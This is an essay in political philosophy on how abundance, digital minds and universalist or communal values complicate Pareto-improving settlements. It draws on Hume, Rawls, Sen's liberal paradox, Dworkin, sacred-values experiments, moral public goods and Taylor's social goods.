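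Whoever makes a digital mind chooses both its starting point and its wishes. Compared with never existing, a mind that owns nothing and barely enjoys its life might still count as better off. Comparing its share with everyone else's would give it a much stronger claim, but its maker could exploit that claim. If eight trillion digital minds joined eight billion humans, an equal division would provide about one galaxy for every 400 minds and leave humans with a thousandth of the total. Anyone who could make minds that shared their aims would therefore have a reason to make as many as possible.

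The order of events may therefore matter more than the rule for dividing resources. If humans claim every galaxy before they create digital minds, those minds start with nothing. Any later transfer to them would make some human owner worse off, and that owner could refuse under a rule that nobody may be made worse off.

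## What happens to values that apply to everyone, everywhere?

Arguments about baselines are mostly arguments about who owns what, and enough wealth might make those pointless. In *Of Justice*, David Hume imagined that nature gave all people everything they could want, without any work. He thought nobody would then have invented property. "Why call this object mine", he asked, if I can pick up another just as good when someone takes it? Air was already like this, and so was land in large countries with few inhabitants. He concluded that extreme abundance would make the rules of justice useless.

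LawAI doubts that such abundance will ever arrive. Even people whose wants have a limit may always prefer slightly more, and if the population keeps growing, the average person may not become astronomically richer.

Even if abundance does arrive, Hume's argument covers only things that one person can take from another, and a missionary who wants to save a neighbour's soul hasn't lost anything of that kind. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls followed Hume in treating scarcity as one reason why people need rules of justice. He added that people also disagree about religion, philosophy and how to live. Rawls thought disputes about justice would disappear among saints who all shared one ideal. However rich they were, saints of two rival faiths could still have many disputes.

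### Why a separate territory doesn't help

Universalist values may need hardly any resources, but they need other people to change what they do, and those people may not want to.

Suppose Cara wants to end all cruelty to animals, but two communities practice it. The egg farmers keep hens in cages because it makes eggs cheaper, and few of them would mind changing. The festival-goers slaughter animals painfully at a yearly ceremony that has defined their community for a thousand years.

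A settlement could give Cara and her allies 99% of an economy that has grown a thousandfold and leave everyone else 1%, which would be ten times the size of today's whole economy. According to Forethought, humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. If everyone else raised chickens at today's rate per unit of output, they would slaughter two billion a day. Someone who wanted as much forest as possible would be delighted with 99%, but Cara would think the world had become much worse, even though she and her allies owned nearly all of it.

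Separate territories suit missionaries even less. If they believe that unconverted people will suffer forever, a treaty that confines each faith to its own territory forbids what they most want to do. Missionaries from two faiths would also want to convert the same people, and each person can join at most one of the two.

Territory does help people who only want to avoid seeing something. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, defends rules that confine pornography shops to certain areas and keep indecent advertisements off the streets. He thinks this does customers little harm if they needn't travel further than people shopping for diamonds or second-hand books. Such rules satisfy someone who doesn't want to see pornography on the way to the grocer, but not someone who thinks nobody should look at it. Dworkin suspects that many people object for both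 reasons, and are partly offended at being reminded of what their neighbours are getting away with.

*Stratified Utopia* concedes that one kind of value doesn't fit its division of the universe. Someone might score the world −1 if there is any suffering on Earth and 0 if there is none. No number of galaxies would compensate this person for a single suffering animal on Earth. The essay has no good answer to such cases but considers them rare.

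The exact scoring rule is probably rare, but ordinary opposition to slavery comes close to it. Few abolitionists would accept one slave-owning island on Earth in return for a galaxy.

### Sen's paradox

Wishes about other people's lives can also bring the idea of a Pareto improvement into conflict with even a very small amount of personal freedom, as Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. His example involves two people, whom he called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that a London jury had cleared of obscenity ten years earlier.

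| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude thinks the book is harmful, and would rather suffer through it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but likes the thought of Prude having to read it even more. Now compare the options in pairs:

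- If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude should decide, and Prude chooses nobody.
- If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide, and Lewd chooses to read it.
- Both of them would rather have Prude read it than Lewd. The Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too, so Prude reading it beats Lewd reading it.

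The three results form a circle. Lewd reading the book beats nobody reading it, which beats Prude reading it, which beats Lewd reading it. If society keeps the book from both of them, it overrides Lewd's freedom, and if it makes Prude read the book, it overrides Prude's. If it respects both freedoms, Lewd reads the book, though both would have preferred that Prude read it.

Sen proved that this problem is general. If people may have any preferences, no rule for making social choices can always obey the Pareto principle and also give at least two people the final say over one personal matter each. The matter can be as small as whether you sleep on your back or your belly, which Sen thought should be up to you even if most people wanted you to choose differently.

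Prude and Lewd conflict because each cares about what the other reads. If each cared only about their own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude wouldn't, and both would be content.

Many critics replied that people can trade their rights away. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd promised not to. Holbo (2009), in *Lewd and Prude*, finds Sen's argument "really bad" for this reason, because two people who freely make a silly bargain are still free. A commenter objected that the state would have to enforce the bargain by punishing Lewd for reading if he picked the book up a week later. Holbo answered that liberals have always accepted state enforcement of some stupid contracts, and that the state can still refuse to enforce extreme ones, such as contracts to become a slave.

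Enforcement matters much more if the contracts last forever. Suppose two colonies each value their own religion at 1 and the other's at −2. Each scores 1 − 2 = −1 if both worship freely, and 0 if both religions disappear. A treaty banning both religions is therefore a Pareto improvement by the colonies' own judgement, and an enforcing AI of the kind Forethought describes could make the ban permanent. The colonists' grandchildren might value their old religion far more than they dislike their neighbours', but they would still be unable to practise it.

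Sen didn't think a better rule for combining preferences could guarantee freedom. According to Schwartz, in *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice*, Sen hoped people would learn to respect each other's privacy and personal choices. That would solve the problem by changing people's preferences, and it would demand a lot of Cara.

### Should wishes about other people count?

Another solution is to leave such wishes out. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin called them external preferences, meaning preferences about what other people do or get. He argued that governments should count only personal preferences, which are about what I do or get myself. In an example from BLTC Research's *Preference*, my wish to be rich should count, and so should yours, but my wish that you be poor should not.

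Dworkin's main objection to counting external preferences is about equality. He argues that adding up everyone's preferences is attractive because it treats people as equals. Nobody would accept a version that gave some people's wishes less weight because others thought them unworthy, but he thinks counting external preferences has the same effect. Suppose some white people want a scarce medicine to go to a white patient rather than to a Black patient who needs it more. If their wish counts, the Black patient may go without the medicine because these people have a low opinion of Black people.

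He also complained of double counting. If non-swimmers support a swimming pool because they approve of swimming, each swimmer benefits from someone else's preference as well as their own. The Victorian Web's *The Traditional Interpretation*, a discussion of John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty, replies that these are two preferences held by two people, and each counts once. It adds the case of parents who would enjoy a theatre more than a pool but care most about their children's swimming. Ignoring that concern seems unfair to them.

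A bigger problem is that Dworkin's rule excludes generous wishes along with spiteful ones. Cruelty to a child still counts as harm to the child, but the majority's belief that such cruelty is wrong doesn't count. Abolitionists' wish to free enslaved people would likewise be excluded, although the enslaved people's own wish to be free would count in full.

Suppose slavery costs 100 enslaved people 10 units of utility each and gains 400 owners 2 units each:

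- Counting only personal preferences, the total is −1,000 + 800 = −200, so slavery should end.
- If 1,000 racists would each be 0.5 happier for knowing that it continued, the total rises to +300, and it should stay.
- If 2,000 abolitionists would each be 0.5 happier without it, the total falls to −700, and it should end after all.

Dworkin's rule gives the right answer here, and the outcome no longer depends on which side has more sympathisers. But with 600 owners instead of 400, the personal preferences alone would add up to +200 in favour of slavery. The enslaved would then need a right that no total could outweigh. Dworkin thinks people have such rights, which he calls "trumps".

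Bargaining can treat the enslaved worse than adding up does, because they may be excluded from the negotiations. If the negotiators also ignore the abolitionists, nobody represents the enslaved. Forethought points out that much past moral progress came from groups who protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Chickens can't do any of that, and people could design digital minds that never complained about serving them. Hume thought that if creatures were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment, we should treat them gently but would owe them no justice. He considered animals a plain example. Other people's external preferences may be the only protection for those who can't bargain.

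### What happened when researchers offered compensation

If Cara's wishes do count, abundance should at least help her compensate people for giving things up, but compensation can make some of them angrier. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this with 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

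All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in question, and some treated an issue as sacred, meaning they would not trade it for peace however much their people gained. These participants, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees.

Each participant responded to a hypothetical peace deal, assigned at random. A third saw a deal that asked for a painful compromise, a third saw the same deal with a material benefit added, and a third saw the same deal with a symbolic concession from the other side. The researchers ran two experiments with each group, and the table shows one of the two.

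| | Compromise | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to their homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
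| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The added benefit made participants who didn't treat the issue as sacred less hostile to the deal, as economists would expect. But it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition, even in experiments where the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity rather than money.

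The symbolic concessions worked much better, although the researchers had designed them to have no material value. The settlers' deal, for instance, already kept refugees out of Israel. Such a concession roughly halved the odds that absolutist students would feel intense anger and disgust, and that absolutist refugees would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. Among absolutist settlers, it cut the odds of strong support for violence to about a quarter. Participants didn't become more confident that the deal would succeed, so the concession seems to have mattered to them in itself.

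Some leaders talked the same way. A Hamas spokesman told the researchers that Israel should first apologise for 1948, "and then we can talk" about negotiating the right of return. A retired Israeli general said Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

The same team later reported similar results elsewhere. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran listing Palestinians, Israelis, Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians among the people he and his colleagues had studied. The backfire occurred with religious issues, such as Islamic law, and with initially secular ones, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. Replications by independent researchers would be more convincing.

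Brain scans offer some indirect support. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* studied supporters of a radical Islamist group in Barcelona. Brain regions linked to weighing downsides were less active when participants said how far they would fight for sacred values than when they answered about other values. The scans also suggested that peers' opinions might make such people more flexible. The review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* warns that such studies chose participants for their extreme views, so the findings may not apply to anyone else.

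It is also unclear whether a vastly larger offer would backfire. One billion dollars a year came to about $140 per Israeli at the time, and growth on Drexler's scale would make far bigger payments possible. Ginges and colleagues predicted that stronger incentives would cause more outrage, because they make it more obvious that someone is putting a price on a sacred thing. But their experiments compared an offer with no offer and didn't test a small offer against a huge one. Other researchers had called such values "pseudosacred" because people in earlier laboratory studies, mainly North American students, found ways to compromise on them when the stakes were high enough.

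### Paying people to stop

In Ord's example of moral trade, Victoria paid Paul to give up meat. Cara could try the same with her two communities. The egg farmers should be easy to persuade. If cages save each farmer $100 a year, paying each one slightly more than that is enough for them to give up cages, however rich they become.

It is harder to pay the festival-goers to give up the festival, and abundance may make it impossible. Suppose the festival is worth as much to each of them today as a 5% rise in income. The table shows how large a rise they would need in exchange for the festival as they get richer, under the log and bounded utility functions from Drexler's model.

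| Wealth compared with today | Rise needed, log utility | Rise needed, bounded utility |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 5% | 5% |
| 10 times | 5% | 100% |
| 20 times or more | 5% | No sum is enough |

With log utility, paying the festival's supporters to give it up stays affordable. If they own 1% of the world's wealth, raising their wealth by 5% would cost 0.05% of the total. With bounded utility, rich people have so little left to gain from money that nobody can pay them to give up even a mild attachment. So the people most content with a modest share, who seemed the easiest to satisfy when the parties were dividing galaxies, may be the hardest to pay to give something up. If the supporters regard the festival as sacred, the offer could also make them angrier.

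People whose values apply everywhere would have to keep paying others everywhere to comply. Schwartz argues that property rights dissolve Sen's paradox, because Lewd could sell the book to Prude, who would lock it away unread. But he assumes that Lewd owns the only copy on the market and that a new Inquisition has burnt the rest. In a rich economy, copies would cost almost nothing, and Prude would have to pay everyone who might print one. Cara has the same problem if she wants to end the caging of hens. If every hen matters to her separately, she gains something each time she pays a community to give up cages. If only complete abolition will do, the last community to sign can demand an enormous price. Others might start caging hens in order to be paid to stop, much as some refrigerant factories produced extra greenhouse gas to earn climate credits for destroying it.

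LawAI expects AI to make such bargains much easier. It appeals to the Coase theorem, which holds that if bargaining is free and everyone is well informed, people will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the legal right at the start. But the initial right still determines who pays. Cara must pay the festival-goers to stop if they have a right to their ceremony, while they must buy her permission if her side has a right to a world without it. If the festival-goers would refuse any price to give up the festival but could never afford her permission, the initial right also determines whether the festival survives.

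In practice, outsiders have often ended deeply held customs by force. Forethought gives the example of polygamy, a defining feature of the Mormon Church in the nineteenth century. The US government put intense pressure on the Church to end it, and in 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but their approval of the change doesn't make it a Pareto improvement by the standards of the Mormons who had to accept it. Force can also spread whatever the stronger side believes, and Forethought's other examples include religious conversion by conquest.

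### A short list of universal bans

Rivals might instead agree to forbid a few things everywhere and tolerate the rest. LawAI imagines a civilisation spread over many planets in which large regions share some basic constitutional rules. The smaller the group of planets, the stricter its rules can be. Forethought's nightwatchman AIs would enforce a similar short list.

Such a list would be very short if every community had to consent. Suppose there are 1,000 communities, and each has an independent 1% chance of regarding a given practice as central to its identity. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. A ban on cages might pass, because people cage hens to save money and would lose little by stopping, but the festival-goers would veto a ban on their festival. If the others outvoted them, the ban would not be a Pareto improvement.

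A narrower ban might do better. If the festival-goers value the ceremony and not the animals' pain, they could accept a rule that the animals must feel nothing. The results from Israel and the Palestinian territories suggest that they would be more willing if Cara's side gave up something it held sacred, or at least acknowledged what it was asking of them. A larger payment might not help. But if they believe the animal must be fully conscious, even the narrower ban takes away something essential.

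Agreement may also get harder with time. Forethought imagines two groups with different moral views, each with a ranked list of the improvements it wants. Both lists might start with curing disease and ending extreme poverty, but as people complete the shared items, they get closer to the ones the groups disagree about. This is a reason to agree on bans early, while people still have other aims in common. But it is also a reason to worry about who writes the bans, since early ones would reflect what people today happen to notice, and most people have never thought about the treatment of digital minds.

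### Rewarding meddlers

If every wish about other people counts, outsiders gain power just by being numerous. Suppose the festival has 10,000 followers, who would each lose 10 units of utility without it, or 100,000 in total. If a billion strangers each disapprove slightly, by 0.001 units, their total is a million. That outweighs the followers' loss, so the festival has to end.

Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, accepted an even stronger version of this, holding that the pleasure of seeing someone you hate suffer is as good in itself as any other pleasure of the same size. According to the Victorian Web, Mill's critic James Fitzjames Stephen drew on Bentham to defend punishment as a way to gratify people's hatred of criminals. On Bentham's view, if enough people enjoyed seeing gay people punished, their enjoyment could tip the balance towards a ban.

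A larger population makes this worse. LawAI doubts that harmful side effects will grow out of control as humanity spreads, because most are local, like the risk of a car crash. But people can disapprove of something from any distance. Someone in another galaxy can object to the festival, and people could create digital minds to object alongside them.

Making objectors pay would discourage some of this, since people who only mildly disapprove won't spend much. That is an advantage over adding up everyone's wishes. But requiring payment favours rich meddlers over poor ones, and it charges Cara for defending animals just as it charges Prude for policing Lewd.

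Ignoring outsiders altogether would be bad for the animals in both of Cara's cases. The egg farmers would each save $100 a year, but the hens would have no protection. The festival-goers would keep what they care about most, and their animals would go on dying in pain.

A test from the philosopher Richard Wollheim might distinguish Cara from the meddlers. He argued that utilitarians should calculate an act's utility as if nobody had yet formed a moral opinion about it. Lewd's reading would then hurt no one, but a caged hen would still suffer. The test therefore supports Cara against both communities, though the festival-goers could reply that losing their ceremony would hurt them too.

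The missionary also thinks that unbelief hurts the unbeliever, whatever anyone's opinion of it. The two of them would have to settle whether that is true before they could agree whether the missionary was meddling.

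## Can individual gains capture what a group values together?

Cara and the missionary wanted strangers to live differently. People can also need each other's help to get something they all already want, and deals between individuals can fail to provide it. A thousand people may each want to save a rainforest, yet none will pay for it alone. A tax could solve that problem. A choir may lose singers to better offers until it stops singing, even though everyone who left chose to go. In that case, it is harder to say whether anything has gone wrong, or who could complain about it.

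### A goal that nobody will fund alone

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) is about cases like the rainforest. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Once it exists, everyone who wanted it is pleased, whether or not they paid.

Suppose 1,000 people each have one unit of wealth. A unit spent privately is worth 1 to the person who spends it and nothing to anyone else. A unit spent on the rainforest is worth 0.01 to each of the 1,000 people.

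- Someone who gives alone loses 1 and gains 0.01.
- If all 1,000 give, each gets 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.
- If 999 give and one person doesn't, that person gets 9.99 + 1 = 10.99.

Everyone would rather have everyone give than have nobody give, but each person would like it even more if only the others gave. An agreement to give together benefits its participants if there are more than 100 of them.

This kind of moral trade can produce much larger gains than the hybrid goods discussed earlier. When two linear groups divide resources equally, even a perfect hybrid can only double what each achieves. The gain from a moral public good grows with the number of people who share the goal.

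Forethought applies this to the far future. In its main example, people can spend money on basic needs, on simulated copies of themselves that nobody else cares about, or on "consensium". Consensium is Forethought's name for whatever everyone values, such as flourishing new civilisations. Total wealth is $100 trillion, and each person values a dollar spent on their own simulations five billion times as much as a dollar spent on consensium.

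| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Simulated copies | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who can't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who can | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If ten billion people agree to give a dollar each, each gets ten billion dollars' worth of consensium for one dollar. That is enough to persuade even people who hardly care about it. If fewer than five billion people were involved, they would spend nothing on it.

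Forethought tentatively concludes that power should be spread widely, but under governments that can tax people rather than among millions of independent territories. It also suggests that how altruistic people are may matter less than which goals they share. If they share a wish to punish wrongdoers very harshly, coordination will help them do so.

These conclusions depend on people sharing some goals and differing on others, and on both kinds being linear. When Forethought tried other utility functions, coordination never reduced spending on shared goals, but spreading power sometimes did. For example, suppose each person wants exactly one unit for themselves and values a unit of the shared good at only 0.0005. A dictator with 2,000 units would keep one and give 1,999, while a thousand people with two units each would keep one each and give 1,000 in total.

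People might also give a fixed fraction of their income to shared goals, however much good each dollar does. If so, neither coordination nor the distribution of power would make any difference. This seems to me the most serious exception, because Forethought itself says it matches how people typically behave today.

### Contracts, taxes and votes

The 1,000 people could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. Nobody could then free-ride, but one careless or stubborn person could stop it from taking effect. Even if each person had an independent 99.9% chance of signing, the chance that all 1,000 would sign is only 37%.

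A contract that needs 900 signatures is less fragile, but it gives each person a reason to hope that 900 others will sign. Forethought models this case with the same numbers, assuming that everyone signs with the same probability. Each person is indifferent between signing and not signing when that probability is about 89.5%. The contract then succeeds about 33% of the time, although it would give each signatory a benefit of 9 for a cost of 1. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.001% of private spending, success would give each of them a benefit of 900 for a cost of 1, but the chance of success is 0.001%.

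Better prediction might not solve this. If a superintelligent organiser could tell who cared about the rainforest and would ask only them to pay, people would have a reason to alter themselves to stop caring before the organiser arrived. The organiser could promise in advance to include anyone who had ever cared, but then each side would try to commit first.

Some people might give without any contract. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many people ask what would happen if everyone reasoned as they do. Someone who thinks this way compares 10 with 1 and gives. Forethought places some hope in a more exotic version called evidential cooperation in large worlds. On this view, my choice is evidence about what similar minds will choose, including minds in parts of the universe that I can never affect. If my giving is a sign that more than 100 people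 who share my goal will give, it is worthwhile even by my own mostly selfish standards. This reasoning removes the temptation to free-ride only for people who accept it and believe that others decide as they do.

For now, Forethought prefers taxation. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people don't care about the rainforest. If the government taxes everyone one unit, the other 600 get 10 each but the 400 lose 1 each, so this isn't a Pareto improvement. Taxing only the 600 is a Pareto improvement, because they still get 6 each and the 400 lose nothing. But then anyone who pretends not to care saves one unit and loses only 0.01 in benefits. A government that wants to avoid both free-riding and guessing at people's motives will probably have to tax some people for things they don't want.

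LawAI gives a reason to expect democracies to supply such goods. It draws on selectorate theory, which assumes that leaders want to stay in power and need a certain number of supporters to do so. In the rainforest example, suppose a leader has 1,000 units of revenue to spend. A dictator who depends on 20 allies can give them 50 units each, which they prefer to a rainforest worth 10 to each of them. An elected leader who needs 501 votes could give each supporter only about 2 units, so the rainforest is the better way to win them over.

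That incentive is much weaker for things that only a minority wants. Ferdman warns in *Why the intrinsic value of public goods matters* that if governments go by citizens' preferences alone, goods that not everyone wants, such as national parks and the humanities, will always be at risk of underfunding. A language with 50 speakers is even worse off, since a leader who needs 501 votes can ignore all 50.

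### Goods that are good "for us"

The choir's problem also applies to languages. The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *Irreducibly Social Goods* (1990) that we can't fully explain the value of some things by adding up what they do for separate individuals.

*Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity* (Keba, 2010) explains Taylor's distinction between two kinds of shared goods. An army protects everyone at once, but it is good only because it benefits each person, so we can understand its value by looking at the separate benefits. Taylor called such goods decomposable. He thought language was different because a sentence has meaning only when a whole language already exists, and nobody could create the language by adding up sentences. A culture likewise provides the ideas people use to decide what sort of life is worth living. Taylor argued that if we value people's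 ability to make such choices, we must also value the culture that makes them possible.

Someone could object that this makes culture valuable only as a tool. Taylor answered that we could replace a tool with another that did the same job, but the experiences a culture offers exist only within it. Rothfork's course notes, *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995)*, quote Taylor's conclusion that cultures are worth fostering "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves".

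Taylor also had in mind things that are good "for us", not just for me and for you. Hoipkemier (2018) gives ballroom dancing, playing in a musical ensemble and friendship as examples, where part of what matters to each person is that they are doing it together. This doesn't require a group mind. As Keba stresses, Taylor accepted that goods are always good for individuals, and denied only that we can understand all of them by studying individuals in isolation.

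Keba objects that Taylor stops at culture arbitrarily, since culture has preconditions too. For instance, people could have no beliefs about what death means if nobody died. If whatever makes choice possible is good for that reason, we would also have to value brute facts like the fact that people die. I think the bigger problem for a settlement is that Taylor's argument shows that people need some culture, but not that they need any particular one. If the last speakers of a small language bring up their children in a large one, the children will still be able to think and choose.

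Vuille (2013), in *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social*, finds that none of Taylor's examples fits a strict reading of his definition. Vuille suggests a clearer definition, which covers things that can be good for one person only if they are good for others too, like a party, which is fun only if the other guests enjoy it. Economists can handle such goods with ordinary utility functions by making each person's enjoyment depend on what the others do. But Vuille accepts that the political consequences Taylor cared about, such as those for self-government, do not follow from this definition.

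### A hundred worshippers and a better offer

Suppose 100 people share a form of worship. It is worth 10 to each of them if at least 60 stay, and worth nothing if fewer stay. Outsiders then offer some of them a life elsewhere worth 12, and everyone who gets an offer takes it.

| Number who leave | Total gain to those who leave | Total loss to those who stay | Does the worship survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
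| 40 | 80 | 0 | Yes |
| 41 | 82 | 590 | No |
| 100 | 200 | Nobody stays | No |

If all 100 leave, each gains 2 and nobody loses, so the change is a Pareto improvement. Someone who looked only at the gains would see total value rise from 1,000 to 1,200 but wouldn't learn that a form of worship had died out.

If 41 leave, the other 59 lose 10 each, so the move isn't a Pareto improvement when everyone is counted. But we don't usually let people block a choice just because it makes them worse off. When a friend moves to another city, you may lose a great deal and still have no right to stop them. So whether the 59's loss should block the move depends on whether they had a claim on the others to stay.

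If the 59 had a claim to the others' staying, the 41 would have to stay or compensate them, and the 41's total gains of 82 can't cover the 59's losses of 590. If the 59 had no such claim, the right baseline for them is a life in which the others may leave whenever they like, and relative to that baseline the departure takes nothing from them. The 59 might also have a weaker claim, such as to a year's notice or to the 41's share of the temple.

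Bargaining could save the worship, because only one of the 41 needs to stay. A payment of slightly more than 2 would be enough, or about 0.04 from each of the 59. But each of the 59 would rather someone else paid. Boileau makes the same point about minority languages, whose speakers may all want the language to survive without wanting to be the only ones who make sacrifices for it. The last person with an offer could also demand up to 590 to stay once the other 40 have left.

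The worship can end even if everyone prefers it to the alternative. Suppose all 100 members get offers worth 9. A member who expects at least 41 others to leave should take the 9, because staying would be worth nothing. If enough people think like this, everyone leaves and ends up with 9 instead of 10.

Abundance could make these losses more likely. Outside offers may keep improving as the world gets richer, while the worship remains worth 10 to each member. Once the 41 have offers worth more than about 24.4 each, they gain enough to compensate the other 59 in full. Everyone could then be better off even though the worship had ended. The 59 might also refuse the money, as the Israeli and Palestinian participants' reactions to payments suggest. On the other hand, people who no longer had to move for work might find it easier to stay.

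A government could keep the worship going by paying 60 members slightly more than 2 each, about 120 in total, to turn down offers of 12. A similar subsidy might work for a language, because children can learn it properly in a tax-funded school. Subsidizing worship works less well if the members value worshipping with people who mean it, because a congregation that comes for the money may not be worth 10 to anyone.

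### Is it a loss if nobody is worse off?

An individualist can say that nothing bad has happened when all 100 people leave for something better. Keba discusses a version of this reply by the philosopher Chandran Kukathas, who argues that anything valuable must be valuable to someone, and that a group has no interests apart from its members' interests. Keba thinks this argument doesn't count against Taylor, who agreed that goods are good for individuals.

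The reply relies on what Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, calls "the Slogan", the principle that one situation can't be worse than another unless it is worse for someone. Temkin believes that the Slogan gives the Pareto test much of its appeal, and that people constantly use the Slogan without defending it. If a situation could be better without being better for anyone, turning down a Pareto improvement need not be irrational.

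Temkin rejects the Slogan. One reason is the non-identity problem, described earlier, which also arises for the worshippers. Once the 100 have scattered, they will have children with different partners. Those children can't complain that they missed a childhood in the old community, because they would never have existed if it had stayed together. Another reason is proportional justice, the idea that people should fare as well as they deserve. If undeserved good fortune makes an outcome worse, it can do so without making it worse for anyone.

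Ramsay (2005) defends the Slogan, arguing that we can explain the importance of freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights by how they affect people, but that we can't explain the importance of equal outcomes this way. If this is right, an individualist can keep most of what people care about in politics.

The Slogan also allows an individualist to agree that the end of the worship is sad. Temkin takes it to mean that one situation can't be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect. Each of the 100 worshippers gained more than they lost, but they did give up something worth 10, so each became worse off in one respect.

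The two sides really disagree only if nobody misses the worship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* describes value-collectivism, a view held by Miodrag Jovanović, on which a group can have value that doesn't depend on what it does for its members. On that view, the end of the worship could be bad even if all 100 had happily forgotten it. I don't know how to settle this. But even if value-collectivism is true, we would need a further argument to show that anyone may make people stay. The case of the 59 who are left behind is more urgent, and individualists can count their losses in full.

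### Who would sign for the group?

If individuals can't protect a shared practice by bargaining separately, the group itself could negotiate. Philosophers disagree about which groups could do this, partly because they disagree about what it takes to have rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think that a right-holder must be able to make choices. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that states, churches and companies can, because their procedures let them form beliefs and goals and act on them fairly consistently. Adina Preda concludes that only organised groups can have rights, which rules out people who merely share a language.

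Others think a group can hold rights if it has interests of its own. Dwight Newman includes cultural groups and even hockey teams. Jovanović's list is nearly the reverse of Preda's. He gives such rights to nations and to ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, but not to companies or trade unions. Haksar (1998) takes a middle position in *Collective rights and the value of groups*, arguing that the interests of individuals ultimately justify a group's rights, but that these rights may not reduce to those of its members.

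In practice, somebody has to sign an agreement on a group's behalf, which favours groups that are already organised. A church can send a bishop to the talks, but the speakers of a dying language would first have to set up a council, and some of them might not accept it.

Voting within the group doesn't reliably protect the practice or the people who want to leave. Suppose the 100 worshippers decide by majority whether members may take outside offers. If 41 have offers, the other 59 can vote to make them all stay, although keeping one would be enough to preserve the practice. If 60 have offers, they can vote to let themselves go. They gain 120 in total, and the remaining 40 lose 400. In both cases the majority gets its way, however much the other side loses.

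A group's leaders may also fail to speak for members who disagree with them. A leader might tell negotiators that the worship is beyond price and so turn down an offer that 41 members want to accept, or might give up the temple in return for a comfortable post. Moltchanova notes that a group's entitlements can conflict with its members' rights, and proposes working out criteria for ranking them.

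A guaranteed right to leave protects dissenters best, but the worship ends when people leave. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) describes this tension for a future world of many separate cultures. One culture may absorb all the others if the borders between them are too open, but if the borders are too closed, people can't leave, and a state might even design new members who never want to. Ramsahoye favours partly open borders and a virtual parliament in which AI systems represent cultures.

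An AI representative could speak for a language community that has no council. But someone would have to decide whether the AI should learn the culture's values from the elders, from young people who want to change the culture, or from those who have already left. The AI might also keep defending the culture after everyone who wanted it was gone.

A reasonable compromise would be to let individuals leave whenever they like while the group keeps what it needs to carry on, such as its land, schools and archives. Departing members couldn't then sell a share of the temple. This would help the 59 rebuild, perhaps with new members, but they might not find any.

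### Knowing why people value something

Part of the difficulty is that a number such as 10 doesn't show why people value the worship. Edelman and colleagues argue that this is a general weakness of describing people by their preferences. A ranking shows that someone prefers A to B, but not whether the reason is conviction, habit or social pressure. It also leaves out what an act means to the people involved, such as the appreciation an audience expresses by applauding. They propose "thick models of value", which would record people's reasons and how their values fit together.

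In one early attempt, an AI system interviewed people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. Some people began with a slogan or a fixed verdict. When the AI asked what they would pay attention to in making such a choice, they talked about things like whether the girl could consult someone with more life experience. Participants then judged which values were wiser in which situations. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

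Edelman and colleagues hope AI negotiators could look beyond self-interest for agreements they can justify to each party and to the institutions that enforce them. Their approach wouldn't by itself give the 59 a say in a deal between the 41 and the outsiders. A negotiator who understood people's reasons might still discover that most of the 41 want a better school for their children and would happily stay if the village had one. Offering money or counting votes could easily fail to reveal that. But Edelman and colleagues say their approach is still mostly theoretical, and agents could lie about their principles as they can about their preferences.

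Knowing people's reasons won't always reveal a deal. If the 41 are leaving because they no longer believe, a new school won't bring back the worship the other 59 want to share with them.
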